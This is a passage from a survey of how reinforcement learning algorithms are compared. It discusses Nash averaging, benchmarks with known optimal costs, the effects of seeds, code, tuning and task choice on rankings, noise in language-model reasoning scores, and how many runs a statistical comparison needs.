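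Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found these problems in real data when they applied Nash averaging to eight algorithms on 54 Atari games. With raw scores, all the weight would go to Skiing, where every score is a large negative number. After they rescaled each game to run from 0 to 1, four algorithms tied for first, and only four games had any weight: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When they added human and random play, the weight moved to Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge. Only Breakout was in both sets, and each time the other 50 games had no effect on the ranking. It is typical for few tasks to have weight, because the game that Nash averaging sets up between algorithms and tasks always has an equilibrium that uses no more tasks than there are algorithms.

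Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each game as a voter that ranks the algorithms by score. Scores then need no normalisation, because points in Pong are never compared with points in Skiing. They tried nine voting rules on the eight algorithms, and Rainbow won under all of them. Only A3C's place relative to the others varied between rules. In this comparison, the rankings were also identical whether agents began with idle moves or from positions reached in human play.

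Voting ignores the size of each win, however. An algorithm that narrowly wins 28 games and loses the other 26 by huge margins beats its rival in a majority vote. Copies of a task also count as extra votes. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they want evaluators to be able to give a task more weight deliberately, but accidental copies also add weight. The voting rule they favour, the maximal lottery, is the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are vote margins. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this rule that also allows other payoffs, such as scores.

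When agents play against each other, their opponents take the place of tasks. The usual rating system, Elo, gives each player one number and predicts the winner from the difference. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among three Go programs that no single number per program can represent. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings can also rise when someone enters more copies of a weak opponent, a problem that Nash averaging avoids.

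In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan and colleagues extended the game to the choice of normalisation. Their second player picks both an environment and a reference algorithm, and a run's score is the share of the reference algorithm's runs that it equals or beats. This prevents anyone from favouring an algorithm by choosing a convenient reference.

Jordan and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs for each algorithm-environment pair and hyperparameters drawn at random for every run. Two algorithms with an automatic step size, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored 0.46 and 0.44. The next scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals, which are wider when the weights come from a game, separated the top two from the rest but were too wide to rank the other nine. All the algorithms performed almost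 optimally with good settings, so PPO's last place mostly reflects how often random settings failed. That failure rate matters to someone who cannot tune the settings, but it also depends on the ranges from which they were drawn.

### Environments built around a known optimum

Weights can settle how to compare two algorithms, but not whether either performs well. On most benchmarks nobody knows the optimal policy, so even the top-ranked algorithm may be far from it. Researchers who use *converse optimality* solve this by first choosing how well the optimal policy should perform from each state, then calculating an environment in which that is true.

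Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, do this for systems of the form

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + w

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and w random noise. The function f describes how the system moves on its own, and g describes how strongly an action affects it. The agent pays a cost c(s, a) at each step and tries to keep the total low. The optimal cost V\*(s), meaning the expected discounted cost from state s under the best policy, must satisfy the Bellman equation:

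V\*(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ · expected V\*(s′)]

Normally f is given and V\* is unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues choose V\*, g and the costs, and solve for f. If all the costs are quadratic, this is fairly easy. In one dimension, with a cost of Qs² + Ra² per step and V\*(s) = Ps² + b, the equation reduces to

(P − Q)s² = H · f(s)², where H = γPR / (R + γPg²)

For example, with cost 1.5s² + a², γ = 0.5, g = 1 and noise of variance 0.1, choosing P = 2 gives H = 0.5 and f(s)² = s², so f(s) = s is a valid choice. The optimal action is −s/2, which halves the distance to zero at each step, and b is 0.2. The best possible expected cost from s = 1 is therefore 2.2. An agent that never acts has an expected cost of 3.3, which is 50% above the optimum. One that always chooses −s/4 has an expected cost of about 2.39, or 9% above the optimum. An ordinary benchmark would show that the second agent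 is better, but not that it is already close to the optimum.

The designer still has some freedom, because f(s) = −s also works. In several dimensions, they can insert a rotation whose angle depends on the state, which makes the system nonlinear but leaves V\* unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues used this to build a robot arm with several joints and a vehicle that responds to its controls with a delay. Before releasing an environment, their software checks the Bellman equation numerically at a grid of points and confirms that the optimal policy keeps the system within bounds.

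They trained five standard algorithms and tested them all with the same start states and noise. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, added a simulated quadrotor with gusts of wind, and a task in which the optimal action jumps suddenly at a boundary. The mean excess costs, as multiples of the optimal cost, were:

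| Task | PPO | SAC | TD3 | A2C | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starts | 332 | 165 | 59 | 2,360 | 2,290 |
| Arm, one fixed start | 65 | 1,510 | 1,530 | 1,110 | 648 |
| Vehicle | 16 | 7,760 | 12,200 | 5,600 | 14,600 |
| Quadrotor | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.44 | 2.18 |
| Sudden jump | 5.1 | 1.05 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 1.18 |

On the arm and the vehicle, even the best algorithm was very far from optimal, which a table of returns alone would not have shown. PPO looks like the clear winner on the vehicle, and Ouerdane and colleagues describe it as near the optimum there, but its excess cost was about 16 times the optimal cost.

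The ranking changed with the starting conditions even though the optimum was known. TD3 was the best algorithm on the arm with varied starts and the worst with a fixed start. Combining the tasks also raises the normalisation problem again, because dividing by the optimal cost makes the vehicle's numbers much larger than the others. A simple average over the arm's two settings and the vehicle ranks TD3 behind A2C, even though A2C's excess cost was 40 times as large as TD3's on the arm with varied starts.

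Unequal training also complicates some of the results. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the training budgets as matched, but later say that PPO and A2C had substantially more interaction with the vehicle than the other algorithms. They believe PPO's lead is too large for this to explain fully, which is plausible, but they did not test it with equal budgets.

Ouerdane and colleagues limited training on the sudden-jump task to 30,000 steps to expose differences in how efficiently the algorithms use data. SAC and DDPG can relearn from stored experience, so a short training run favours them over PPO, and the order might change with more training. It is also unclear which versions of the task the averages include. The text refers to four versions with a proven optimum, but the caption of the results table includes a fifth that fails the condition for optimality.

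The same method can produce many related environments, so it can be used to test whether an algorithm is consistent. Ouerdane and colleagues report an earlier experiment with 160 unstable control problems, divided equally between two versions of PPO that differed only in whether the optimiser, the rule that updates the network's weights, was Adam or RAdam. The variance of their costs relative to the optimum differed by a factor of about 2.6 (p ≈ 0.00002). A minor implementation choice can therefore change how reliable an algorithm is across tasks, although this result does not show which optimiser gives better average performance.

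Comparing an agent with a known optimum takes more care when the agent cannot observe the full state. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 12, the best policy with the same observations incurs 10, and a policy that observes the full state incurs 7. Only 2 of the 5 units of excess cost are due to poor learning, since no policy limited to the agent's observations could avoid the other 3. Ouerdane and colleagues therefore calculate the optimum for the information the agent has.

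The main weakness of these environments is their lack of realism. The designer chooses f to fit the desired optimum, so although the "arm" has terms that resemble gravity and the coupling between joints, it does not model any actual arm. In the basic construction, actions must affect the next state linearly, costs must be quadratic and the noise must be Gaussian. The quadrotor task relaxes two of these conditions by passing the agent's commands through a nonlinear but invertible function and allowing other kinds of noise. The noise must still be independent from step to step, which excludes a gust that lasts for several steps. The sudden-jump task has only two dimensions, and its optimum is exact for continuous time, while the agent acts every 0.05 seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that doing well on their tasks does not guarantee good performance where these assumptions fail.

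## Controlled experiments on what changes a ranking

A theorem can show that a ranking might reverse, but experiments are needed to find out how often real algorithms change rank, and why. In the most informative experiments, researchers keep most of a comparison fixed and change one condition, such as the seed, the code, the amount of tuning or the choice of tasks.

### Seeds, networks and codebases

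In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran an early set of these experiments on four continuous-control algorithms: TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. Most tests used two simulated robots from Gym, the one-legged Hopper and the running HalfCheetah. The researchers changed one setting at a time, trained each agent for two million steps, and used five seeds per result.

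Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over training gave p = 0.0016. If one group had been labelled as a new method, readers would have taken the graph as evidence of an improvement. However, there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two equal groups, and some splits will show a larger difference than others. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons based on five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

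The size of the neural network had a larger effect. With two hidden layers of 64 units, PPO and TRPO nearly tied on Hopper, scoring 2,790 and 2,674. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a size also common in published work, TRPO scored 2,980 and PPO only 61. Henderson and colleagues found that each PPO update changed the policy about 33 times as much in the larger network, so PPO probably needed a lower learning rate or a stricter limit on its updates. A team that enlarged the network but kept the other default settings could wrongly conclude that PPO can't learn the task.

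Researchers who use DDPG often multiply every reward by a constant during training. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change what the algorithm learns. On HalfCheetah, DDPG could fail to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. The effect differed between environments, so no single multiplier would be fair in all of them.

Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO and three of DDPG, using the same hyperparameters for each algorithm:

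| Algorithm and task | First codebase | Second codebase | Third codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, HalfCheetah | 1,939 | 834 | 205 |
| TRPO, Hopper | 2,674 | 1,303 | 2,828 |
| DDPG, HalfCheetah | 4,198 | 2,771 | 1,573 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 1,632 | 593 | 749 |

On HalfCheetah, the best DDPG codebase had more than twice the return of the best TRPO codebase, but the weakest DDPG codebase had a lower return than the best TRPO one. The ​second difference is within the noise of five seeds, but changing the DDPG code was still enough to remove DDPG's lead. One of the three TRPO codebases was the worst of them on HalfCheetah and the best on Hopper, so researchers can't avoid the problem by picking one "good" implementation.

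The ranking also depended on the task. In a comparison of all four algorithms at their default settings, DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against about 1,255 for TRPO, but TRPO led by 2,965 to 1,632 on Hopper and by 214 to 31 on Swimmer. It can also be hard to tell from the scores what the agents learned. DDPG's Hopper mostly stayed upright until the time limit, because the environment gives a bonus for not falling. In Swimmer, an agent can score about 130 by curling up and flailing, so a rising learning curve doesn't prove that it has learned to swim.

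### Improvements that come from the code

Different codebases can produce different scores because they contain steps that the papers barely mention. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured how these steps affect the comparison between PPO and TRPO.

Both algorithms try to keep each update to the policy small. TRPO does this by solving an optimisation problem with an explicit limit on how far the policy may move. PPO, which is newer and simpler, clips its objective, so that the algorithm gains nothing from pushing an action's probability beyond a set range. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's better results. However, the standard PPO code also had nine extra features that the TRPO baselines lacked, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. These features have little to do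 with clipping, and most can be added to TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms with and without them, training at least 80 agents for each result:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

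In the usual comparison, between the first and last rows, PPO wins on all three tasks. When both algorithms have the extras, PPO wins on Walker2d, roughly ties on Hopper and loses on Humanoid.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and the largest differences in each column support this. They go too far when they add that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are the same. On Humanoid, TRPO with extras led PPO with extras by 224 points, with confidence intervals far apart. Tuning may explain some of that lead, because they searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but used the standard combination for PPO.

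In a larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built more than 50 choices of this kind into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Because the best value of one setting often depends on another, they varied related settings together at random. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, roughly the best score a team could expect after trying 20 random settings.

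Starting with smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network improved performance on Humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention how these weights are set. That is more than PPO's 38% lead over TRPO on Humanoid in the usual comparison above. Other choices helped on some robots and hurt on others. Normalising the value estimates, for example, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly hurt Walker2d. Clipping the value estimates, one of the nine PPO extras, made performance worse at every threshold tried.

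Andrychowicz and colleagues also found evidence that the algorithm itself matters. When they changed only the policy update rule and kept the rest of the code the same, PPO's rule did best on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. This is a fairer test than comparing two separate codebases, though the shared settings started close to PPO's defaults and may have favoured it.

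### Tuning on 114 datasets

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Nabil Omi and colleagues examined tuning and the choice of tasks in offline learning. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Half of the datasets involve continuous control, such as walking robots and robot hands, and half are Atari games. All ten algorithms ran on the continuous tasks and five on Atari. Some of the algorithms learn from rewards, while others imitate the recorded actions. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

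Omi and colleagues found that BCQ beat IQL before tuning but lost to it afterwards. They ran the original developers' code on 49 datasets, using either the recommended settings or those from the most similar published dataset, and compared the results with their own tuned versions. The order reversed on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a score of 1, with no credit for scores above 1. The tuned versions of both algorithms also came from a different code library, so some of the change may be due to the code.

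Another experiment kept the library the same and compared its default settings with fully tuned ones on 25 environments. Six algorithms had an interquartile mean of 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 after tuning. An untuned baseline is therefore at a large disadvantage, as Patterson and colleagues found with DQN. Omi and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by replacing each default with the median value from the best runs on other environments. These new defaults scored 0.70 without any tuning on the target task.

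### Hyperparameters compared with seeds

A researcher with a limited budget has to choose between trying more hyperparameter settings and repeating the same setting with more seeds. Omi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the scores by their mean for 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, both across hyperparameter settings and across five seeds of a single good setting. Hyperparameters caused more variation in 92% of the pairs, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying settings.

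That result depends on how bad the worst settings are. The search allowed learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, and agents will barely learn with some of the settings in that range. Among the best quarter of settings, hyperparameters and seeds caused about the same amount of variation. A researcher who has tried only a few settings should therefore try more before adding seeds, but comparing two well-tuned algorithms still requires several seeds.

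*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studies offline agents that learn to reach goals, also found little variation between seeds. The average variances correspond to a standard deviation of roughly three to eight percentage points in the success rate. This is small compared with the effect of a bad setting, but could hide a difference of a few points between two good algorithms.

### How much tuning a ranking needs

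To measure how much a ranking changes, Omi and colleagues use Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings of the same algorithms pair by pair. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Suppose one benchmark ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The benchmarks agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping C and D instead would also give 0.67, so τ doesn't show whether a disagreement affects the winner, which is often what readers care about most.

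Omi and colleagues checked how many trials a search needed to reproduce the ranking from the full search. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. This is reasonable for finding a good policy, but on continuous tasks it may not be enough to tell which of two close algorithms is better. The same number of trials may also tune one algorithm more thoroughly than another. ACT, an algorithm that imitates short sequences of actions, had six settings to tune, while the similar VQ-BeT had twelve, so 50 trials cover ACT's options much more densely.

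The most important setting differs between algorithms. On Atari it was the learning rate for all five, but on the continuous tasks it was the discount factor for BCQ and network size for Decision Transformer. Tuning only the learning rate will therefore help some algorithms more than others.

### Choosing the tasks

Even with full tuning, the winner depended on the tasks. ACT came first on the 57 continuous datasets as a whole. Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often a different algorithm came first by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap:

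| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets the rate fell to about 10%. These sizes are realistic, since the continuous-control evaluation in the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 datasets. Omi and colleagues also looked for subsets that favoured particular algorithms, and found a subset of 12 datasets on which ACT won clearly, a subset of 10 on which Decision Transformer did, and a subset of 12 on which BCQ did. A researcher could therefore publish a benchmark of ordinary size that supports any one of the three.

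These percentages probably understate the problem, because each subset is compared with a suite that includes it. A subset of 20 contains more than a third of the 57 datasets, so its ranking should resemble the full one more than a ranking on 20 new tasks would. But the strongest algorithms had similar overall scores, so some changes of winner are between algorithms that are almost equally good.

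The source of the data also affected the rankings. Omi and colleagues grouped the continuous datasets by whether the recorded actions came from people, scripted controllers, imitation-trained policies, reinforcement learning agents, or a mixture of planners and reinforcement learning. The average τ between the rankings of different groups was about 0.17, so roughly four in ten pairs of algorithms changed order from one group to another. Random groups of the same sizes had an average of about 0.26, so the groups' small size explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. ACT led on human data, IQL on data from reinforcement learning agents, and BCQ on scripted data.

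Some algorithms ranked very differently on continuous control and Atari. CQL came last overall on the continuous tasks but scored 0.91 on Atari, where the leader, a simple method that imitates the more successful recorded episodes, scored 0.99. BCQ led on the scripted continuous datasets but scored only 0.05 on Atari. Plain imitation often ranked near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but after tuning it came second on Atari and near the middle on the continuous tasks.

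The study has two main limits. It covers only offline learning, where every algorithm receives the same data. An agent that collects its own data can learn from poor experience after an unlucky start, so seeds may matter more for algorithms such as PPO and DQN. The rankings also depend on the ranges in which Omi and colleagues searched for settings. They checked whether the best settings were unusually close to the edges of those ranges, which would suggest that better ones lay outside. This was not the case for most algorithms. CQL had the largest excess, about five percentage points, so a wider search might have helped it. However, the original CQL code performed about as well as their tuned version, so the search ranges alone are unlikely to explain CQL's last place.

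### Two environments called Hopper

Researchers can also choose different tasks unintentionally, because environments with the same name may differ. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared the Hopper in Gym with the one in the DeepMind Control Suite, another popular collection. Both use the MuJoCo simulator and have the same goal, hopping forward.

DeepMind's robot has one more joint than Gym's. Gym's version ends the episode when the robot falls, whereas DeepMind's runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls, and gives it no reward while it is down. DeepMind's version also keeps the reward at each step between 0 and 1.

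Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms with 30 seeds each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. On Gym's version of Hopper, MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC. On DeepMind's version, they got no reward, while SAC made some progress. Researchers who tested on only one version could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to learn a model, depending on which version they used.

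Early episode endings seemed a likely explanation, so Voelcker and colleagues removed them from Gym's version. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so early endings cannot explain ALM's failure on DeepMind's robot. The problem also doesn't affect every algorithm that learns a model, since TD-MPC2 does well on DeepMind's Hopper. All the algorithms Voelcker and colleagues tested first appeared in papers that used the Gym version, and their designs may have come to fit it.

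The choice of version also affected a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which receives no reward from the task and tries to learn a varied set of behaviours. In the original paper, it learned different ways of moving on Gym's Hopper, but on DeepMind's version it learned to fold the robot into different static poses. DIAYN's objective requires only that behaviours be easy to tell apart, and static poses are. DeepMind's version also doesn't end episodes early, so the robot loses nothing by lying down. The movement that made the original results impressive therefore came partly from the environment.

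By Castro's definition, the two versions of Hopper are different tasks, so different scores are to be expected. But Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for legged movement in general. If success on one version doesn't carry over to another, it is weak evidence about other legged robots.

### Reasoning models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, often by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that the results of comparing these models also change easily.

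Many of the comparisons use AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score changes from one attempt to the next. Across 20 evaluations of the same model with different seeds, the standard deviation on small tests like this one was between 5 and 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, could move a model's average by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved it by up to 8 points.

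Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one protocol, with the same hardware and software and ten evaluations per model on the smallest tests. The following models all started from R1-Distill, a small model from the company DeepSeek, and had further training with reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
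|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The large gains originally reported for Open-RS disappeared in the new test. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, and that most of the other gains fall within the normal variation of the starting model.

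This standard is stricter than necessary, because the average of ten evaluations varies only about a third as much as a single one. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain it. The better reason to doubt the lead is that it shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems. FastCuRL also deserves more credit, since it beat DeepScaleR on three of the six tests in the full comparison.

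Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on models with less prior training. It raised the MATH500 score of one 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math from 64.3% to 79.4%. Noise is therefore a problem mainly when researchers compare methods with similar scores.

### Training language models more than once

Those repeated evaluations all tested models that had been trained once. The evidence on how much results vary between training runs is mixed.

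*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness runs have the higher average, but with only one run of each, either objective could have scored higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises against claiming a two-point gain from a single training seed.

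*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found less variation when it compared its own method, EAPO, with five others using three training seeds. On one of its two models, the variation was small for every method. EAPO also kept its lead on most tests when the evaluation seeds changed. Three seeds are too few to measure variation well, but the result suggests that some training setups are much more stable than others.

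The largest of these controlled comparisons trained about 240 models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used the same code, data and model family for every method, and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SGRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates new answers during training. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) imitates correct answers. DPO, IPO and SimPO learn from pairs of better and worse answers, while KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The percentages of correct answers at two model sizes were:

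| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | not run |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Among the five methods tested at both sizes, nine of the ten pairs change order (τ = −0.8), a nearly complete reversal that Li describes as complete. The comparison excludes SGRPO, the winner at the smaller size, because Li did not run it on the larger model.

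Li used the same learning rate for every method and size. Given JumpStart's results, this looks like a serious weakness. SFT improved the larger model by only 0.6 points and might have done better with another rate. Li also found that a software bug had made supposedly different seeds produce identical training runs. After Li fixed it, the standard deviation for DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model was 2 points. Several results for the largest model still have a standard deviation of exactly zero, so they provide no estimate of training noise.

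The scoring rule may explain much of the reversal. The main results count an answer only if it has the right format. Li reports that, on the largest model, a more flexible rule would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raise SFT's by 3.9. That would put SimPO at about 80.9% and SFT at about 80.3%, shrinking the gap between first and last place from more than nine points to less than one.

Li also tested 20 versions of DPO on the smaller model, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. However, ORPO averaged about four points more than DPO, and with so few seeds the corrected test could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

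## Statistical studies of how many runs a comparison needs

Henderson and colleagues used ten TRPO runs to show that comparisons based on five seeds can mislead. Other researchers have estimated how often this happens by training the same algorithms many times and drawing small samples from the results. They found that the usual three to five runs are often too few to tell competing algorithms apart.

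### False positives and power

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compare two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah as if they came from different algorithms, though both use the same implementation of DDPG. The first set looks clearly better, and a significance test gives p = 0.031.

A significance test begins by assuming that two algorithms have the same average score. The p-value is the probability that chance would then produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. With this threshold, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good algorithms should produce a false positive, meaning a significant result when there is no real difference.

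Colas and colleagues checked the actual false positive rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG and testing the groups against each other. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows one algorithm's scores to vary more than the other's, gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on the bootstrap, a resampling method explained below, gave one about 10% of the time.

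A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 new algorithms, of which 20 are better than the baseline and 80 are equally good. A test with 27% power detects about five of the 20. By chance, about two of the other 80 also appear better, so more than a quarter of the apparent improvements are false. With 86% power, about one in ten are false. Patterson and colleagues therefore warn against reading p as the probability that a result is wrong. They cite simulations suggesting that as many as 26% of results with p = 0.05 may be wrong.

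### Calculating the number of runs

The number of runs needed depends on how large the difference between two algorithms' average scores is compared with the variation between runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of each algorithm's scores, which measures how far runs typically fall from the average, and let d be the true difference between the averages divided by σ. If the averages are 3,000 and 3,500 and σ is 1,000, d is 0.5.

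With n runs of each algorithm, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true difference. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly at that threshold, the measured one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

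dσ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per algorithm, and half a standard deviation takes about 63. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when samples are small, because it treats the standard deviation as known.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, estimated power by simulation. With normally distributed scores, Welch's test detected the difference in these percentages of comparisons:

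| Runs per algorithm | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 37 |
| 5 | 9 | 27 | 77 |
| 10 | 19 | 55 | 99 |
| 20 | 34 | 86 | not given |
| 50 | 69 | not given | not given |
| 100 | 94 | not given | not given |

They also trained SAC and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and SAC's average was higher by 0.93 standard deviations. They estimate that 10 to 15 runs would be enough to detect this difference, fewer than the 18 the formula gives.

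Many well-known papers used far fewer runs. Jordan and colleagues point out that one, three or five seeds are common in highly cited work, including the papers that introduced DDPG, PPO, SAC and Rainbow. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) looked at the 18 papers at ICML 2022, a major machine learning conference, that used MuJoCo robot tasks. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

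With five runs, the measured difference usually has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is one standard deviation, a significant result will usually exaggerate it by half or more. A paper that reports results on several tasks provides more evidence than this calculation suggests, because a consistent lead across tasks is less likely to be luck.

Researchers rarely know the standard deviation in advance, so Colas and colleagues suggest estimating it from a pilot study. They compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, even with a one-sided test, and that ten runs would reduce that chance to 19%. With ten runs, the difference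 was significant (p = 0.0037).

However, a pilot study of five runs can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, underestimating the standard deviation by 40% made seven runs appear sufficient when the comparison needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true average or difference, so unlike a significance test, it shows how large a difference might be. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The proportion that actually do is called the coverage.

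The standard interval for an average is

average ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. With a standard deviation of 100 points, the interval extends 248 points either side of the average for three runs, but only 72 for ten.

This interval assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which is often untrue in reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions showed no significant departure from normal. Some of the rest were lopsided, and others had two peaks.

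The bootstrap computes a confidence interval without assuming that the scores' distribution has a particular shape. Suppose five runs score 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900. A computer randomly draws five scores from this list, allowing repeats, and records their average. One draw might be 200, 200, 400, 900 and 100, which averages 360. The computer does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

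The bootstrap only resamples scores from completed runs, so it can't account for a rare failure that none of those runs included. Patterson and colleagues found this problem when they ran DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of runs did extremely badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and the agent then looks better and more consistent than it is.

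In one example with ten runs, the bootstrap and three other methods gave confidence intervals that missed the true average. A more conservative method based on Bernstein's inequality gave an interval that included it, but its intervals were so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

Experts disagree about when to use the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues recommend it as the default for most comparisons, while Colas and colleagues advise against using it to test for a difference with fewer than 50 runs. In their simulations with five runs, the bootstrap detected a difference of one standard deviation 46% of the time, against 27% for Welch's test, but it also produced far too many false positives. Welch's test is therefore the safer choice for a single task with five or ten runs, although it can also produce extra false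 positives when the scores are skewed.

### Running Atari 100k again

A benchmark suite gives more data than a single task, since five runs on each of 26 games produce 130 scores. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this is enough for Atari 100k, where most published results came from three or five runs. They trained five published algorithms, and a variant of one of them, 100 times on every game. They then drew smaller sets from these runs to see what results a typical paper might have reported.

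Published results had ranked both CURL and OTR above DER. CURL's lead did not hold, and the new runs suggested that DER was better than OTR.

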